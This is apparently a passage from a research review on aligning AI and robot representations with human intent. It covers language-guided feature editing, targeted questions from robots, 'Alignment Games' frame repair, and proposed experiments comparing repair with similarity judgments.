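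When a feature is missing, a person may be able to add it in words. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a user tells the robot not to spill coffee on a laptop. A language model can then add distance from the laptop as a feature, broaden it to all electronics, and remove features that no longer matter. In seven simulated navigation tests, this method scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 0 is the worst possible behaviour and 1 is the best. A method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00.

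Twelve people also tried the method and rated it better at understanding their intent than two alternatives. The researchers told them which preference to teach, so the study didn't test whether people notice for themselves that a feature is missing. In the delivery example, a customer could complain that the shop had promised noon, and the language model could add lateness as a feature. This would work only if the system had a record of the promise.

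Corrections like these take effort. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) reduces this effort by having the robot identify the features that people taught poorly and ask about those. When the robot asked only a few questions, this method did up to 30.8% better in simulation than a standard one. But it probably wouldn't discover the promise, because the robot needs some representation of a feature before it can ask about it.

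### Repairing a concept during the task

Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026), in *Alignment Games*, propose that people and AI systems detect and repair differences in their concepts as they work, rather than match a stored target. In their main example, someone asks for a poster that is "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The AI system adds cartoons and bright colours, but the person wanted bold shapes and less text.

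They describe each side's interpretation as a *frame*. A frame lists the attributes that matter, the preferred value of each, how they depend on one another, any constraints, and what takes priority. A game starts when something suggests that the two frames differ, such as a disappointing draft. One side then makes a move to find or fix the difference, the other accepts, rejects or modifies it, and both check the result. The paper lists 34 moves, which fall into three groups:

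- changing the information available, for example by saying that people will see the poster from across a hallway
- changing the reasoning, for example by suggesting a comparison with a children's museum
- changing the frame directly, for example by ranking readability above novelty

The game ends when any remaining differences no longer matter for the task, which the paper calls *task-sufficient* alignment. The theoretical analysis in *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (2026) leads to a similar stopping rule, that agents need to resolve an ambiguity only if it affects their interaction.

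In the delivery example, an assistant could show the dispatcher that its frame for a good delivery contains only speed and route. The dispatcher could then add the promised time and put it first. Neither would need to rate pairs of deliveries, and the assistant could use a different frame for the next task.

No experiment has yet shown that this framework works better than ordinary prompting. Subramonyam and colleagues apply it to problems reported with three systems, including a quiz generator that did poorly at identifying what mattered in a textbook passage. They suggest moves that might have helped, but acknowledge that they may have misdiagnosed the problems. They also warn that the frame an AI system displays may not reflect its internal processing. A user could correct the displayed frame without changing whatever caused the mistake.

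How much human effort this takes is also unknown. Subramonyam and colleagues divide the work into finding the difference, choosing a repair, and checking that it worked. They note that current systems leave most of this to the user. A system could do more by showing its frame or asking about likely differences, but each question interrupts the user, and a repair can spoil parts of the result that were already right.

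Similarity judgments take more work at the start but can be reused. SIRL's ten participants answered 1,000 similarity questions in total, and the resulting embedding also helped with people who hadn't contributed to it. The table of 50 actions took 28,000 ratings, and a full table of 500 actions would need about 2.9 million with the same number of ratings per pair. Repair needs no such table, but people may have to repeat the work for each new task.

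Repair also depends on someone noticing the problem in time. If the first sign of a difference is a customer's complaint, the assistant has already broken the promise. The dispatcher and the assistant might also agree on a frame that leaves out the customer. Before an action that is hard to undo, the system should therefore show its frame, and someone who represents the people affected should check it.

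The two approaches could work together, with similarity judgments providing a first guess and repair correcting it. Researchers could test whether the combination is worth the effort by comparing stored similarities alone, repair alone and both together on the same tasks. Some tasks should include pairs like *A* and *B*, which differ only in a property that the original judges ignored. Researchers should count harmful actions as well as minutes of human time, because a method that saves effort by letting the first few promises be broken may not be worth using.
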